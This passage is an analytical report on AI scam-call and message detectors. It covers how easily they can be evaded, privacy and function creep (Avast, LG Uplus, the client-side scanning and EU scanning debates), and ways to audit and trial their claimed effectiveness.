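The example assumes that smaller screeners are as hard to beat as a large one. A small company sees fewer attacks and has fewer people to study them, and if its screener cost only £10,000 to beat, attacking it would pay again. A large operator can also spot a new script after a handful of reports and protect all its users at once, though a dominant operator is a more attractive target for break-ins. Having many brands may not help if they are built on the same language model, because they may share its blind spots and a script that gets past one could get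 past the others.

Using different kinds of checks is probably better than having many similar products. A phone that analyses the conversation, a network that checks the number and a bank that scores the payment fail for different reasons, and each can still learn from millions of users. Tailoring filters to each person also helps, as when Graham's spam filter learned to treat the word "Lisp" as a sign of legitimate email. But this works mainly against bulk scams, because a scammer who targets one person can find out such details about them.

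### Whether to publish the detector

Publishing a detector lets outsiders find its faults and check what it does with people's messages. Nelson and colleagues could study SpamBayes because anyone could download it, and they published both an attack on it and a defence. But publishing a detector also lets scammers test disguised messages against it in private, without limit.

Lowd and Meek's results suggest that keeping a filter secret helps only modestly. A spammer with no access to the filter had to add roughly four times as many words to beat naive Bayes, and 17 times as many to beat the maximum entropy filter, as one who could send test messages, but still beat both. Secrecy helps even less for a detector that runs on phones.

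A sensible compromise for a detector that runs on a server is to publish how it works, what data it uses and how often it is wrong, while withholding the current weights, thresholds and newest training examples. Independent researchers could examine the withheld material if they agree to report faults to the operator first. The operator should assume that scammers will eventually learn it too.

Some checks remain almost as effective when scammers know exactly how they work. Google has publicly explained how Android uses a bank's app to check whether the bank is really calling. A scammer who has read the explanation still can't make the app confirm a fake call, and has to call from a different number or choose a different scam.

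## Limiting what else the access can be used for

An assistant that can find a fake recruiter among Marta's chats could just as easily find her diagnosis, her debts or her politics. Thieves could exploit that information, and the operator could sell it or train other products on it. A government could demand it, or tell the operator to search for something else. The gradual use of a system for purposes other than its original one is called function creep.

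### When the filter is the way in

An email gateway has to process attachments from strangers to check them. In October 2022, attackers began exploiting a flaw in the code that screened attachments on a gateway made by Barracuda. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868)* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes the investigation by Mandiant, a security firm that Barracuda brought in. A specially made attachment let the attackers run commands on the gateway, even if nobody at the receiving company opened the email.

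Many of the emails looked like clumsy junk mail, probably on purpose. The attackers lost nothing if the gateway labelled an email as spam, as long as it still examined the attachment, and security analysts had little reason to investigate spam.

Barracuda discovered the attacks in May 2023, about seven months after they began. Mandiant concluded with high confidence that the attackers were spying in support of China. They had taken selected data, moved from some gateways into the rest of the victim's network, and used others to email new victims. Almost a third of the affected organisations were government agencies. When Barracuda released fixes, the attackers altered their malware within days, and the company told affected customers to replace the devices. The FBI confirmed that even patched devices remained at risk.

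Similar attacks have continued. *Cisco Patches Zero-Day RCE Exploited by China-Linked APT in Secure Email Gateways* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a flaw in Cisco's spam quarantine feature. Attackers had been using it since at least late November 2025 (Cal-CSIC, *Cal CSIC Cyber Advisory Remote Execution Affecting Multiple Cisco Products*). In September 2026, *Cisco patches actively exploited email gateway zero-day (CVE-2026-76461)* (Zorz, 2026) reported that attackers had broken into Cisco gateways that year through another flaw. In October, Fortinet warned of attacks on its FortiMail gateway that could expose passwords, stored mail and connected systems (Jones, 2026, *Fortinet warns that critical flaw in FortiMail is facing exploitation*).

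Companies may still be safer with a gateway than without one, since it blocks attacks every day. But a buyer should ask what a thief would get by breaking into the system. A thief who breaks into a phone gets one person's messages, while the amount exposed on a server depends on how long the operator keeps messages. If the operator keeps them for T days and the thief has access for d days, the thief can read T + d days' worth, because new messages keep arriving.

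| How long the operator keeps messages | Thief found after 5 days | Thief found after 220 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deletes them at once | 5 days' worth | 220 days' worth |
| Six months | About 185 | About 400 |
| 18 months | About 550 | About 770 |

The last column matches the earliest Barracuda break-ins. Compared with keeping messages for 18 months, deleting them quickly cuts the loss by 99% if the operator finds the thief within five days, but by only about 70% if finding the thief takes 220 days.

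### Browsing data that a security company sold

An antivirus product has a good reason to see which websites people visit: to warn them about dangerous ones. Advertisers want the same information. In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the antivirus company Avast of collecting people's browsing records through its software since at least 2014, storing them indefinitely and selling them without proper consent. Avast had bought a rival antivirus company, Jumpshot, and turned it into an analytics business. Jumpshot sold the records to more than 100 companies until 2020, while Avast advertised its products as a way to block tracking.

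Avast said an algorithm removed identifying details first. The FTC alleged that some of the data still had a unique identifier for each browser and could include every site visited, with exact times. That can be enough to identify someone who regularly visits one employer's staff page, one school and one clinic. Under a contract with the advertising group Omnicom, Omnicom would get every click from half of Jumpshot's customers in six countries and could combine the clicks with data brokers' records on individual people.

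Avast settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. The FTC's final order in June 2024 required Avast to pay $16.5 million, banned it from selling browsing data for advertising, and made it delete the data it had given Jumpshot and any algorithms derived from that data. The FTC has since sent 103,152 customers nearly $15.3 million, or about $148 each.

The order came four years after the sales ended. Customers couldn't have discovered the sales by testing the product, which might have blocked dangerous sites perfectly well. Finding this kind of misuse requires examining where the data goes.

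### From transcripts to recordings

The Korean carrier LG Uplus reuses calls more openly than Avast reused browsing records, and for a purpose closer to fraud protection. Its ixi-O app detects phone scams, transcribes calls and summarises them. The company promoted the app as on-device AI, but in December 2025 a mistake exposed some of the data it kept on servers.

The Asia Business Daily's *On-Device AI, Supposedly Secure* reports that the app showed 36 customers' call records to 101 other people who had just installed or reinstalled it. The records included the other party's phone number, the time of the call and a summary of the conversation. LG Uplus blamed a configuration error and an employee's negligence. Few customers were affected, but the summaries also described people who may never have installed the app.

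The scam detector wasn't the source of the leak. Scam detection and the conversion of speech to text both ran on the phone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Some Features Not Fully On-Device, Processed via Server*. But the phone sent the text of calls to a server to be summarised, and LG Uplus kept the summaries for up to six months so that customers could retrieve them after changing phones. A buyer who asked only whether scam detection ran on the phone would have received a true answer and missed the risk. According to the privacy policy, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had also received full transcripts, kept for 18 months, to help improve the service.

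After the leak, LG Uplus promised to move as many features as possible onto the phone. However, *LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집* (박, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company began collecting raw call audio to train its AI, having previously used only transcripts. The company keeps the audio on servers in South Korea for 18 months. Customers can refuse and still use the app, but deleting the app doesn't withdraw their consent.

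LG Uplus has a good reason to want audio, because a transcript loses the signs of an artificial voice. It also normally requires consent from everyone on the call, which many laws do not. But one person's consent is enough if the app flags the call as a scam and the user reports it. Suppose Marta had agreed to the collection, the app had mistaken Daniel for a scammer, and she had reported him. LG Uplus could then keep the recording for 18 months, including his mention of his chemotherapy, without asking him, even though he would have the strongest reason to object.

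LG Uplus gradually expanded its data collection without having to abandon the app's original purpose. Keeping summaries made it easier to change phones, transcripts improved the service, and audio may improve scam detection. An operator can guard against this kind of expansion by treating each new kind of data as a new product and justifying its collection separately.

### The dispute over Google's call screening

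In May 2024, Google demonstrated the call feature it later launched as Scam Detection. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, warned that the feature prepared the way for scanning on every device. She argued that a phone listening for scams could soon listen for signs that someone is seeking reproductive care or planning to blow the whistle on an employer.

The cryptographer Matthew Green imagined service providers refusing to carry a message unless the phone attached a zero-knowledge proof that it had scanned the content. The proof would not reveal the message. Apps that didn't scan would stop working.

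Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, replied in *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024) that the danger comes from reporting to a third party, not from analysis on the phone. He had campaigned against Apple's 2021 plan to check iPhone photos for child abuse images because that system would have reported matches. Google's detector would tell only the user. He also pointed out that email programs have filtered spam locally for decades and critics had offered no evidence that Google planned any other use.

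Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's own device before encryption or after decryption. By that definition, Google's Scam Detection for encrypted texts already does it. The best-known argument against the practice is *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and other security researchers:

1. A phone contains photos and notes that its owner has never sent to anyone, so a scanner on the phone can search more than a wiretap can.
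2. The scanner looks for whatever its target list or model specifies. The owner usually can't inspect this, and an update can change it.
3. After that, only policy limits the search, and a government can change the policy or put pressure on the company.
4. The scanner searches everyone, including people whom nobody suspects of anything.

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises *Bugs in Our Pockets* as concluding that client-side scanning is bulk interception spread across every device. But *Bugs in Our Pockets* mainly concerns systems that reveal their matches to the authorities, so it supports both Kobeissi's distinction and his opponents' fears about what might happen later.

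To turn a scam detector into a surveillance tool, someone would have to change what it looks for and send the results elsewhere. Kobeissi's comparison with spam filters understates how easy it has become to change what a detector looks for. Retraining a word-counting filter to find political messages would take many labelled examples, but a language model may need only a new instruction. Sending the results elsewhere is easier to detect because researchers can monitor a phone's network traffic, though a few extra bytes in a routine encrypted upload could escape notice.

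Kobeissi's test also misses harm that doesn't require the phone to send out any information. Android already hangs up on some callers who impersonate banks. A government that controlled the blocking rules could make phones cut off an opposition party's helpline.

A mistaken report to the police would also do much more harm than a mistaken private warning. If the first assistant in the threshold example sent its alarms to the police, more than 98% of the reports would be about innocent callers. An operator that added police reporting without changing the threshold would therefore put thousands of honest people under suspicion.

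Since 2024, several scam detectors have begun sending information to others. The recipients include banks and relatives in South Korea and, if users opt in, Google's servers. LG Uplus and its partner bank will also consider working with the police. Google's call detector still keeps its analysis on the phone.

Kobeissi was right about the product Google launched, but Whittaker and Green better predicted that such products would gain more connections. These connections are meant to stop fraud, and there seems to be no public evidence that a government has used them for anything else. Still, Kobeissi asked for evidence that local detectors would start reporting, and the Korean services now provide some.

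### Scanning law in the European Union

The EU's law on child abuse material is a partial test of whether permission to scan expands over time. In 2021, lawmakers gave messaging services a temporary exemption from the ePrivacy Directive so they could scan for this material voluntarily. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that could extend scanning to encrypted messages.

In March 2026, the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the temporary exemption, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption lapsed on 3 April. In July, a new regulation restored it until 3 April 2028 but excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

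Negotiators have also provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*. That would probably exclude client-side scanning too, but the rest of the law was still in dispute at the start of December 2026:

| | At least nine governments | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Images already confirmed as abuse | Yes | Yes |
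| New images | Yes | No |
| Grooming in conversations | Yes | No |
| Whose messages providers may search | Any user's | Specific users', with prior approval |

*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament wants a judge to give that approval. National ambassadors were due to discuss their negotiating position on 2 December, and the next talks with Parliament were set for 8 December. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning before the ambassadors' meeting, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a page by a campaigner against the law.

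These events partly support each side of the 2024 dispute. The temporary exemption will have lasted about seven years if it runs until 2028, and many governments want to extend scanning from known images to conversations. To detect grooming, software has to follow a relationship as an adult gradually gains a child's trust. This is technically much like detecting a romance scam, so once phones can detect one, it becomes harder to argue that they can't detect the other.

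However, Parliament made protecting encrypted messages a condition for discussing detection at all, and it has prevailed so far. France's representative described dropping encrypted content as a concession to Parliament, which suggests that governments could ask to include it again. For now, the EU is moving away from the future Green described.

There is a case for scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, says that matching known images of child sexual abuse is effective and preserves privacy. The argument is weaker for detecting grooming, because a model has to interpret a conversation and will sometimes misread an innocent one.

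### When the state runs the assistant

If the police run the assistant, the government already has its users' information. China's Ministry of Public Security launched the National Anti-Fraud Center app in 2021 to warn people about suspicious calls and other fraud. That September, the *Financial Times* reported that police had used it to identify and question people who had visited overseas financial news sites. The report relied on accounts from people the police had contacted, so it doesn't establish how common this was. But it describes the kind of function creep Whittaker feared, while the app's stated purpose was still to prevent fraud.

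In late November 2025, India's telecoms department ordered phone makers to install its anti-fraud app, Sanchar Saathi, on all new phones and to stop users from disabling it. The app lets people report suspected fraud and block stolen phones. The government withdrew the order within days, after strong public criticism. Nobody had shown that the app spied on people, but because it was compulsory, users couldn't have refused any new functions added through updates.

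Governments can also obtain information from private operators. Chinese law requires telecom and internet companies to provide technical access and help with decryption. India can order large messaging services to identify who first sent a message, though only for serious offences and when less intrusive methods won't work. Neither rule requires companies to scan messages, but an operator that stores transcripts or scam scores has more to hand over than one that stores nothing.

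### Which remedies restrain which party

No single remedy is effective against thieves, the operator and governments in every situation.

| Remedy | Thieves | Operator | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting channel | Nothing to steal from a server | Can't reuse what it never receives | Must order a new channel |
| Short retention | Get less old material | Less to reuse or sell | Less to demand |
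| Separate custody | Must break into another system | Needs permission to see the history | Can go to the custodian |
| Published code | Can find flaws too | Changes become visible | Secret orders are harder to carry out |
| Outside audit | Auditors may find the flaws first | May expose misuse | Little effect |
| Choice of provider | Each break-in may expose fewer people | Can lose customers | Little effect if one law binds every provider |
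| Duty of loyalty | Little effect | Must not use the data against users | Little effect against a lawful order |

A screener with no way to report what it finds gives the broadest protection. An operator can run it in a part of the phone without network access, so that a new instruction to look for political speech couldn't by itself send the results to anyone. But the phone then can't trigger a hold on a bank payment, alert a relative or send the operator examples of scams the screener missed. If one of those functions is worth having, the phone can send a risk flag with no other details, and only to the bank or relative who needs it.

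When content has to reach a server, the next best protection is to delete it soon afterward. This would have made Avast's stored records much less valuable, and deleting the ixi-O summaries after a week would have left fewer for the app to display to strangers. But a government can order an operator to start keeping data, and a company can change its retention period, as LG Uplus did when it added recordings.

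*Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (Schneier, 2025) proposes separating people's data from the AI systems that use it. Each person would have a data store that could work with several companies' models. The person could decide which parts each model may read, withdraw that permission quickly and see who has accessed the data. Schneier also wants protection against attackers who change the data, which matters for scams because a criminal could add a fake number to someone's list of trusted contacts.

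Schneier helps develop such a product at the company Inrupt, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Storing Marta's data separately from the assistant would make it easier for her to change assistants without losing the history that helps detect a slow scam. But it wouldn't stop a dishonest model provider from copying whatever she lets it read. The store would also be a tempting target, and a scammer who can talk her into sending money may be able to talk her into granting access to it.

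Publishing the code makes secret changes harder. For a screening assistant, the model's instructions and the list of places it sends results matter more than its exact weights. An operator can publish the instructions and the list, and record every change in a public log, while still withholding the thresholds that would help scammers. Users also need a way to confirm that they are running the published version. Publication makes a government's secret order to change the assistant more likely to be discovered, but it can't prevent a government from ordering a change openly.

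Outside auditors can find what customers can't see. Avast's settlement requires an independent assessor to review its privacy programme regularly, according to Stein (2024). But auditors depend on evidence the company has kept. *개인정보위, KT에 과징금 539.8억* (안, 2026) reports that in July 2026 South Korea's privacy regulator found that KT had deleted logs from some hacked servers and given investigators false information. The regulator also asked prosecutors or police to investigate LG Uplus for reinstalling or scrapping servers connected with a suspected leak before the regulator's inquiry began. Both companies run scam detectors, though neither case concerned one. An operator should therefore send its access logs to an independent custodian as they are created, so that it can't delete them later.

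The ability to switch providers can deter an operator from misusing its access only if users can find out about misuse and leave without losing protection. Avast's customers had many other antivirus products to choose from but didn't know they had a reason to switch. If the phone maker's built-in assistant is the only one with access to calls, a user may have to buy another phone to switch. Regulators could make switching easier by requiring phone makers to give rival assistants the same access, though each additional assistant would also need security checks.

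A duty of loyalty would forbid an operator to use people's information against their interests, even if they had clicked "I agree". Lawyers and doctors already have similar duties, and the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed one for companies that hold personal data. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that company directors also owe duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. This conflict would be strongest for an operator funded by advertising. Charging for subscriptions wouldn't remove it, because the operator could still earn more by also selling the data.

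The duty needs a penalty that removes the profit from breaking it. Making Avast delete the algorithms derived from its users' data was a useful step, since a fine alone could have left the company with products built from that data. A duty owed only to the user would still leave Daniel unprotected. The law could cover him too by letting an operator use a caller's words only to decide whether to protect the person being called, unless the caller separately agrees to other uses.

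## Checking whether a deployed system protects people

The Korean carrier KT reported that the scam detector in its Whowho calling app analysed more than 46.8 million calls in 2025, and that its accuracy rose from 90.3% in the first quarter to 97.2% in the fourth, according to Kim in *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time*. KT also estimated that the detector prevented about 71 billion won ($48 million) of losses in the first half of the year, according to Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025). A buyer would need to find out what KT counted to know how many customers kept money they would otherwise have lost.

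### What KT meant by accuracy

KT said in April 2025 that it got the first figure by examining 1,528 calls that the app flagged "Caution" or "Danger" in its first two months, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. A translated statement in Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* describes these calls as "verifiable", which suggests that KT left out alarms it couldn't check.

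The 90.3% is therefore a kind of precision, not the share of all calls that the app judged correctly. If the later figure of 97.2% were that share, the app would have misjudged about 1.3 million of the year's 46.8 million calls.

KT counted about 1,380 of the 1,528 alarms as correct. But only 392 involved a number on the police blacklist or a caller impersonating police or prosecutors, and KT didn't explain how it confirmed the other 988 or so. If only the 392 were real scams, precision would be 26%. The true figure is probably higher, since scammers often use numbers that nobody has reported yet.

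KT checked only calls that the app had flagged, so its figure doesn't measure how many scams the app missed. An app that flagged only the ten most blatant scams each month could score 100%. The rise to 97.2% might mean that the model improved, or that KT raised the threshold for flagging calls and missed more scams. KT also admitted to false alarms on calls about bills and payments, and planned to reduce them partly by extending its whitelist of trusted phone numbers, which would raise precision even if the model didn't improve.

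### How 392 alarms became 16 billion won

KT's first estimate of prevented losses, also from April 2025, was about 16 billion won. It used the government's average loss for a phone scam in 2024:

392 calls × 41 million won ≈ 16 billion won

KT's estimate assumes that all 392 people would have lost an average amount and that the alarm saved every one of them. But many people hang up on a fake prosecutor without any help, and some ignore the alarm and pay. If 5% of the 392 would have paid, and the alarm stopped 30% of those, it would have prevented about six losses, worth roughly 240 million won. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

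KT didn't explain the 71 billion won in the same way. If it used the same average, the total represents about 1,730 calls. Kim's article reports 3,000 scams prevented in all of 2025, which is roughly consistent. But the article is a machine translation, so that number is worth checking against KT's Korean announcement before anyone relies on it.

### Totals that are too large to be rescues

Phone scam losses in South Korea reached a record 1.2578 trillion won in 2025, or 53.84 million won per victim, according to 최 (2026, *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대…"송금 전 차단 체계로 바꿔야"*). That implies about 23,400 victims, a figure useful for checking companies' claims.

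LG Uplus reports about 5,500 detections a month and 95% accuracy, according to the *Case Study* from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. That would be 66,000 a year from one company's app, almost three times the number of victims in the whole country. The Cheat, a private fraud-prevention service, detected an average of 33,412 suspicious transactions a day in 2025, more than the year's total of phone-scam victims (though it covers other kinds of fraud too). These detections may be correct, because most attempted scams fail, but they can't all have stopped someone from being scammed.

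SK Telecom and the police used AI to analyse malicious apps and protected 643 people in three months, according to the OECD's *AI System Prevents Large-Scale Voice Phishing Losses in South Korea* (2026). They estimated that this would avert 163.8 billion won of losses a year. If they kept protecting people at that rate, the estimate would come to about 64 million won per person, more than the average victim lost in 2025. They therefore seem to have assumed that everyone protected would otherwise have been scammed.

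Google's total of more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month is even harder to interpret. Google says in a footnote that the total includes every call or message Android blocked and every alert it gave users about possible spam or scams. A blocked advert for car insurance therefore counts the same as a warning that stops someone from sending their savings to a criminal. The total also rises when spammers send more messages or when the software wrongly flags more legitimate ones.

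In November 2026, KT introduced a similar count for customers in a report that shows a personal security score and a record of blocked threats (박, 2026, *KT, 고객 통신 보안 상태 점수로 보여준다*). A customer with a long record may be well protected, or may just get a lot of spam.

An operator can intervene more often without protecting people any better. 최 reports that Korean financial firms froze 57,990 accounts used for fraud in 2021 and 102,307 in 2025, but the share of stolen money returned to victims fell from 35.9% to 26.3%.

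### The counts that would settle it

To judge a call screener like KT's, a regulator would need these counts for the same users over the same period:

| Count | What it would show | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls screened, and calls skipped | How much of the risk the app covers | Totals from users' phones |
| False alarms | Precision, and the burden on honest callers | Follow-up questions to a random sample of alerted users |
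| Scams without an alarm | Recall | Victims' reports, matched with whether the app was running |
| Warnings ignored | Whether alarms change what people do | Payments made soon after an alarm |
| Money lost, with and without an alarm | Whether the app reduces harm | Bank and police records |

The fourth row matters even when a bank receives the alarm. Korean banks flagged about 550,000 suspicious transactions but delayed or restricted only 12% of them, according to 이데일리's *보이스피싱 의심거래 55만건 탐지했지만…송금 제동은 12%뿐* (2026). Regulators blamed the banks' fear of complaints. The banks may also have been right to let many of these payments through, since most alarms about rare events are false. To find out, someone would have to check how many of the other 88% were scams.

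KT is well placed to collect the last two counts because in April 2025 it began sending alarms to K-Bank, an online bank that can see whether the customer then tries to transfer money.

### What would have happened anyway

Even perfect counts wouldn't show how many victims would have escaped without the alarm. For that, an operator needs a comparison group.

A Korean education programme shows why a fall in fraud should be compared with the change in areas without the programme. From June to October 2026, 26 retired police officers taught scam prevention in the 14 parts of Seoul with the most phone and online fraud. *“보이스피싱 52.9% 증발”...토스뱅크·경찰청 합작 ‘동네 베테랑’의 위력* (지, 2026) reports that cases there fell by 52.9% between June and September compared with a year earlier. But cases also fell by 45.9% in areas without the programme.

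If the 14 areas had followed the trend elsewhere, 54 of every 100 earlier cases would have remained, instead of 47. The programme therefore accounts for at most seven of the 53 cases that disappeared. Even those seven are doubtful, because the organisers chose areas with unusually high numbers of cases, and such areas often improve by more than average the next year without any help.

### A randomised rollout

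The warden experiment had a comparison group because it assigned wardens at random. An operator can do the same with a real product by randomising who gets it first. Many companies already release features in stages, so a trial needn't delay protection for long. In November 2026, KT launched version 3.0 of its detector, which also analyses the caller's voice and manner of speaking, according to 이데일리's *“말투·목소리까지 분석해 보이스피싱 잡는다”…KT, AI 탐지 3.0 출시* (2026). If KT had given the new version to a random half of its customers six months before the rest, it could have measured whether the update saved customers money.

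A trial of a new assistant might run as follows:

1. Publish the main outcome in advance. It should be the money customers lose to scams through any channel, according to bank and police records, and not the number of alarms.
2. Choose at random which customers get the assistant now and which get it in a year.
3. Compare everyone in the first group with everyone in the second, including people who never switched the assistant on. People who choose to use it may already be more careful than those who don't.
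4. Record the harm as well, such as missed calls from doctors and delayed payments.
5. Keep collecting reports after the year ends, because victims of slow scams often report them late.

The trial has to be large because few people lose money to a scam in any one year. Let p₁ be the share of customers who do so without the assistant, and p₂ the share with it. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% risk of finding one by luck when there is none, each group needs about

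7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

customers. If one customer in 1,000 would normally become a victim, the formula gives:

| Reduction in victims | Customers in each group |
|---|---:|
| 50% | 47,000 |
| 20% | 350,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

If only 40% of the first group switch the assistant on, a 20% reduction among them is an 8% reduction for the whole group, so each group needs about 2.3 million people. Detecting a fall in money lost takes more customers than detecting the same percentage fall in the number of victims, because a few people lose enormous sums. It takes roughly five times as many if the standard deviation of victims' losses is twice the average loss. Google, Samsung and the large carriers could run such a trial, but a small vendor would have to join with others.

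A trial can be much smaller if it includes only calls that the assistant flags. The phone randomly shows or withholds the warning, and researchers compare how often the calls lead to a loss. Suppose 2% of flagged calls lead to a loss without a warning and 1.4% do with one. By the same formula, the trial would need about 7,300 flagged calls in each group.

The operator should withhold warnings only for scores near the threshold, where it doesn't know whether a warning does more good than harm, because staying silent about a probable scam would be hard to defend. For higher scores, it could warn everyone and test one wording against another. The small trial can't replace the large one, because everyone in it has the assistant and there is no way to tell whether having one makes people careless.

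### Fraud that moves elsewhere

A trial can also make an assistant look better than it is if scammers turn to people who don't have it. Suppose two equal groups would each have 100 victims without the assistant. One group gets it and has 80, but scammers spend the time they save on the other group, which has 110. The trial would show 27% fewer victims in the protected group, although the total fell only 5%, from 200 to 190.

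Scammers usually can't tell which phones have an assistant, so this may not matter much in a small trial. It becomes more likely once protection is so common that scammers abandon phone calls altogether. An operator can look for displacement in three ways:

- Record losses by channel, including chat apps, social media and cash handed over in person. If losses from calls fall by 1 million won and losses from chats rise by 800,000, the assistant has saved only 200,000.
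- Vary the share of people protected, for example 20% in some towns and 80% in others, and compare unprotected people in the two sets of towns. This can work for scams on local marketplaces, but a criminal who dials numbers all over the country won't notice the difference.
- Follow losses at other banks and carriers, because criminals may move to companies with weaker checks.

A trial can also understate the system's effect if protection spills over to the comparison group. For example, one user's report may lead a carrier to block a number for everybody.

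In South Korea, scammers still reached 94% of phone-scam victims by call or text in the first eight months of 2026, according to 최. This is only weak evidence against a large move to other channels, because the police may count investment and romance scams on chat apps separately.

### What national losses can't settle

Total losses across a country include displaced fraud, which makes them a tempting substitute for a trial. They have moved in both directions:

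| Country and period | Change in losses | A change around the same time |
|---|---:|---|
| South Korea, 2025 compared with 2024 | +47% | KT launched its detector in January 2025 |
| South Korea, January to September 2026 compared with a year earlier | −57.5% | More phones had call screening, and the government began a crackdown |
| Britain, 2025 compared with 2024 | +19% | Banks had to refund most victims from October 2024 |
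| Singapore, first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier | −17.9% | Police could restrict victims' accounts from July 2025 |

The Korean figure for 2024, 854.5 billion won, comes from GSMA. A reader might conclude from the first row alone that call screening increases fraud, or from the second row alone that it halves fraud.

The second row has too many possible explanations:

- 한 (2026), in *보이스피싱 민관 대응 통했다…1년새 범죄 발생 40% 뚝*, reports a government review that credited AI detection of suspicious calls and cooperation between agencies and companies.
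- 이데일리's *올 들어 보이스피싱 49% 줄어…24시간 상담·번호 선제차단 효과* (2026) points to round-the-clock reporting and early blocking of phone numbers.
- OECD's *AI-Assisted Crackdown on Phone Number Spoofing Reduces Phishing Scams in South Korea* (2026) describes an operation in which police and KT found 5,580 devices that disguised callers' numbers, and police arrested 84 suspects.
- The government credited joint work across departments and efforts to cut off criminals' money, according to 이 (2026), in *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓*. That campaign began in October 2025, after criminals in Cambodia had kidnapped and defrauded Koreans.

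All of these may have helped. Losses averaged about 329 billion won a quarter in the first nine months of 2025, fell to about 271 billion in the last quarter, and then averaged 140 billion in 2026. KT's detector had been running since January 2025, so its launch alone probably doesn't explain a fall that began in the autumn.

The size of the fall supports the same conclusion. There were 9,413 fewer cases in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. Even if KT did prevent 3,000 cases in 2025, the 2025 total already reflected that, so KT could help explain the fall only if it prevented more cases in 2026.

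In November 2026, the lawyer Noh Jin-hong argued against making carriers compensate scam victims at a seminar held by the Korean phone companies' association. One of his reasons was that losses rose in Britain after banks became liable, but more than halved in South Korea without such a rule. South Korea also lacked the rule in 2025, when its losses reached a record, so choosing that year would have supported the opposite conclusion. The direction of a trend can also depend on what an analyst counts. Frontier Economics found that British scam losses fell over the period it studied, while UK Finance recorded the 19% rise for 2025.

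A comparison within one country would be more informative than one between Britain and South Korea. Samsung's call detector is on by default but needs version 8.0 or later of the company's One UI software. Researchers could compare how scam losses changed among owners of the oldest phones that can run it and the newest that can't. The two groups would differ in age and income, but probably less than the two countries do.

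### What an auditor needs to see

Samsung and all three Korean carriers analyse calls on the phone itself, according to Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time*, so an auditor has few central records to check. An auditor could still test a detector thoroughly without reading anyone's conversations, given access to:

- The working detector, with a way to play it thousands of test calls. Kang, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone*, offer a public set of conversations for testing models that detect phone scams. The auditor should add unpublished calls, including honest ones from debt advisers and hospitals, because developers may have trained on the public set.
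- The definitions behind every published figure, the number of alarms left out as unverifiable, and the dates on which the operator changed the model, threshold or whitelist.
- Weekly totals of calls screened, alarms, dismissed alarms and successful appeals, divided by language and age group where the groups are large enough to hide individuals.
- A match between victims' reports and the assistant's status. An independent body could replace names with codes, check whether the assistant was on and whether it gave a warning, and release only the totals.
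- The full results of every trial, including those that found no benefit.
- A list of everywhere the assistant sends data, and logs of who has used that data.

Phones can supply some of these totals without revealing what happened on any particular one. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many users had an alarm last week. Each phone secretly tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. If a fraction p of users had an alarm, the share of phones that report "yes" will be about

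0.5p + 0.25

If 30% of phones report "yes", p is about 10%. Nobody can tell whether Marta's "yes" came from an alarm or from the second toss. With a million phones, though, the estimate of p would usually be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true value.
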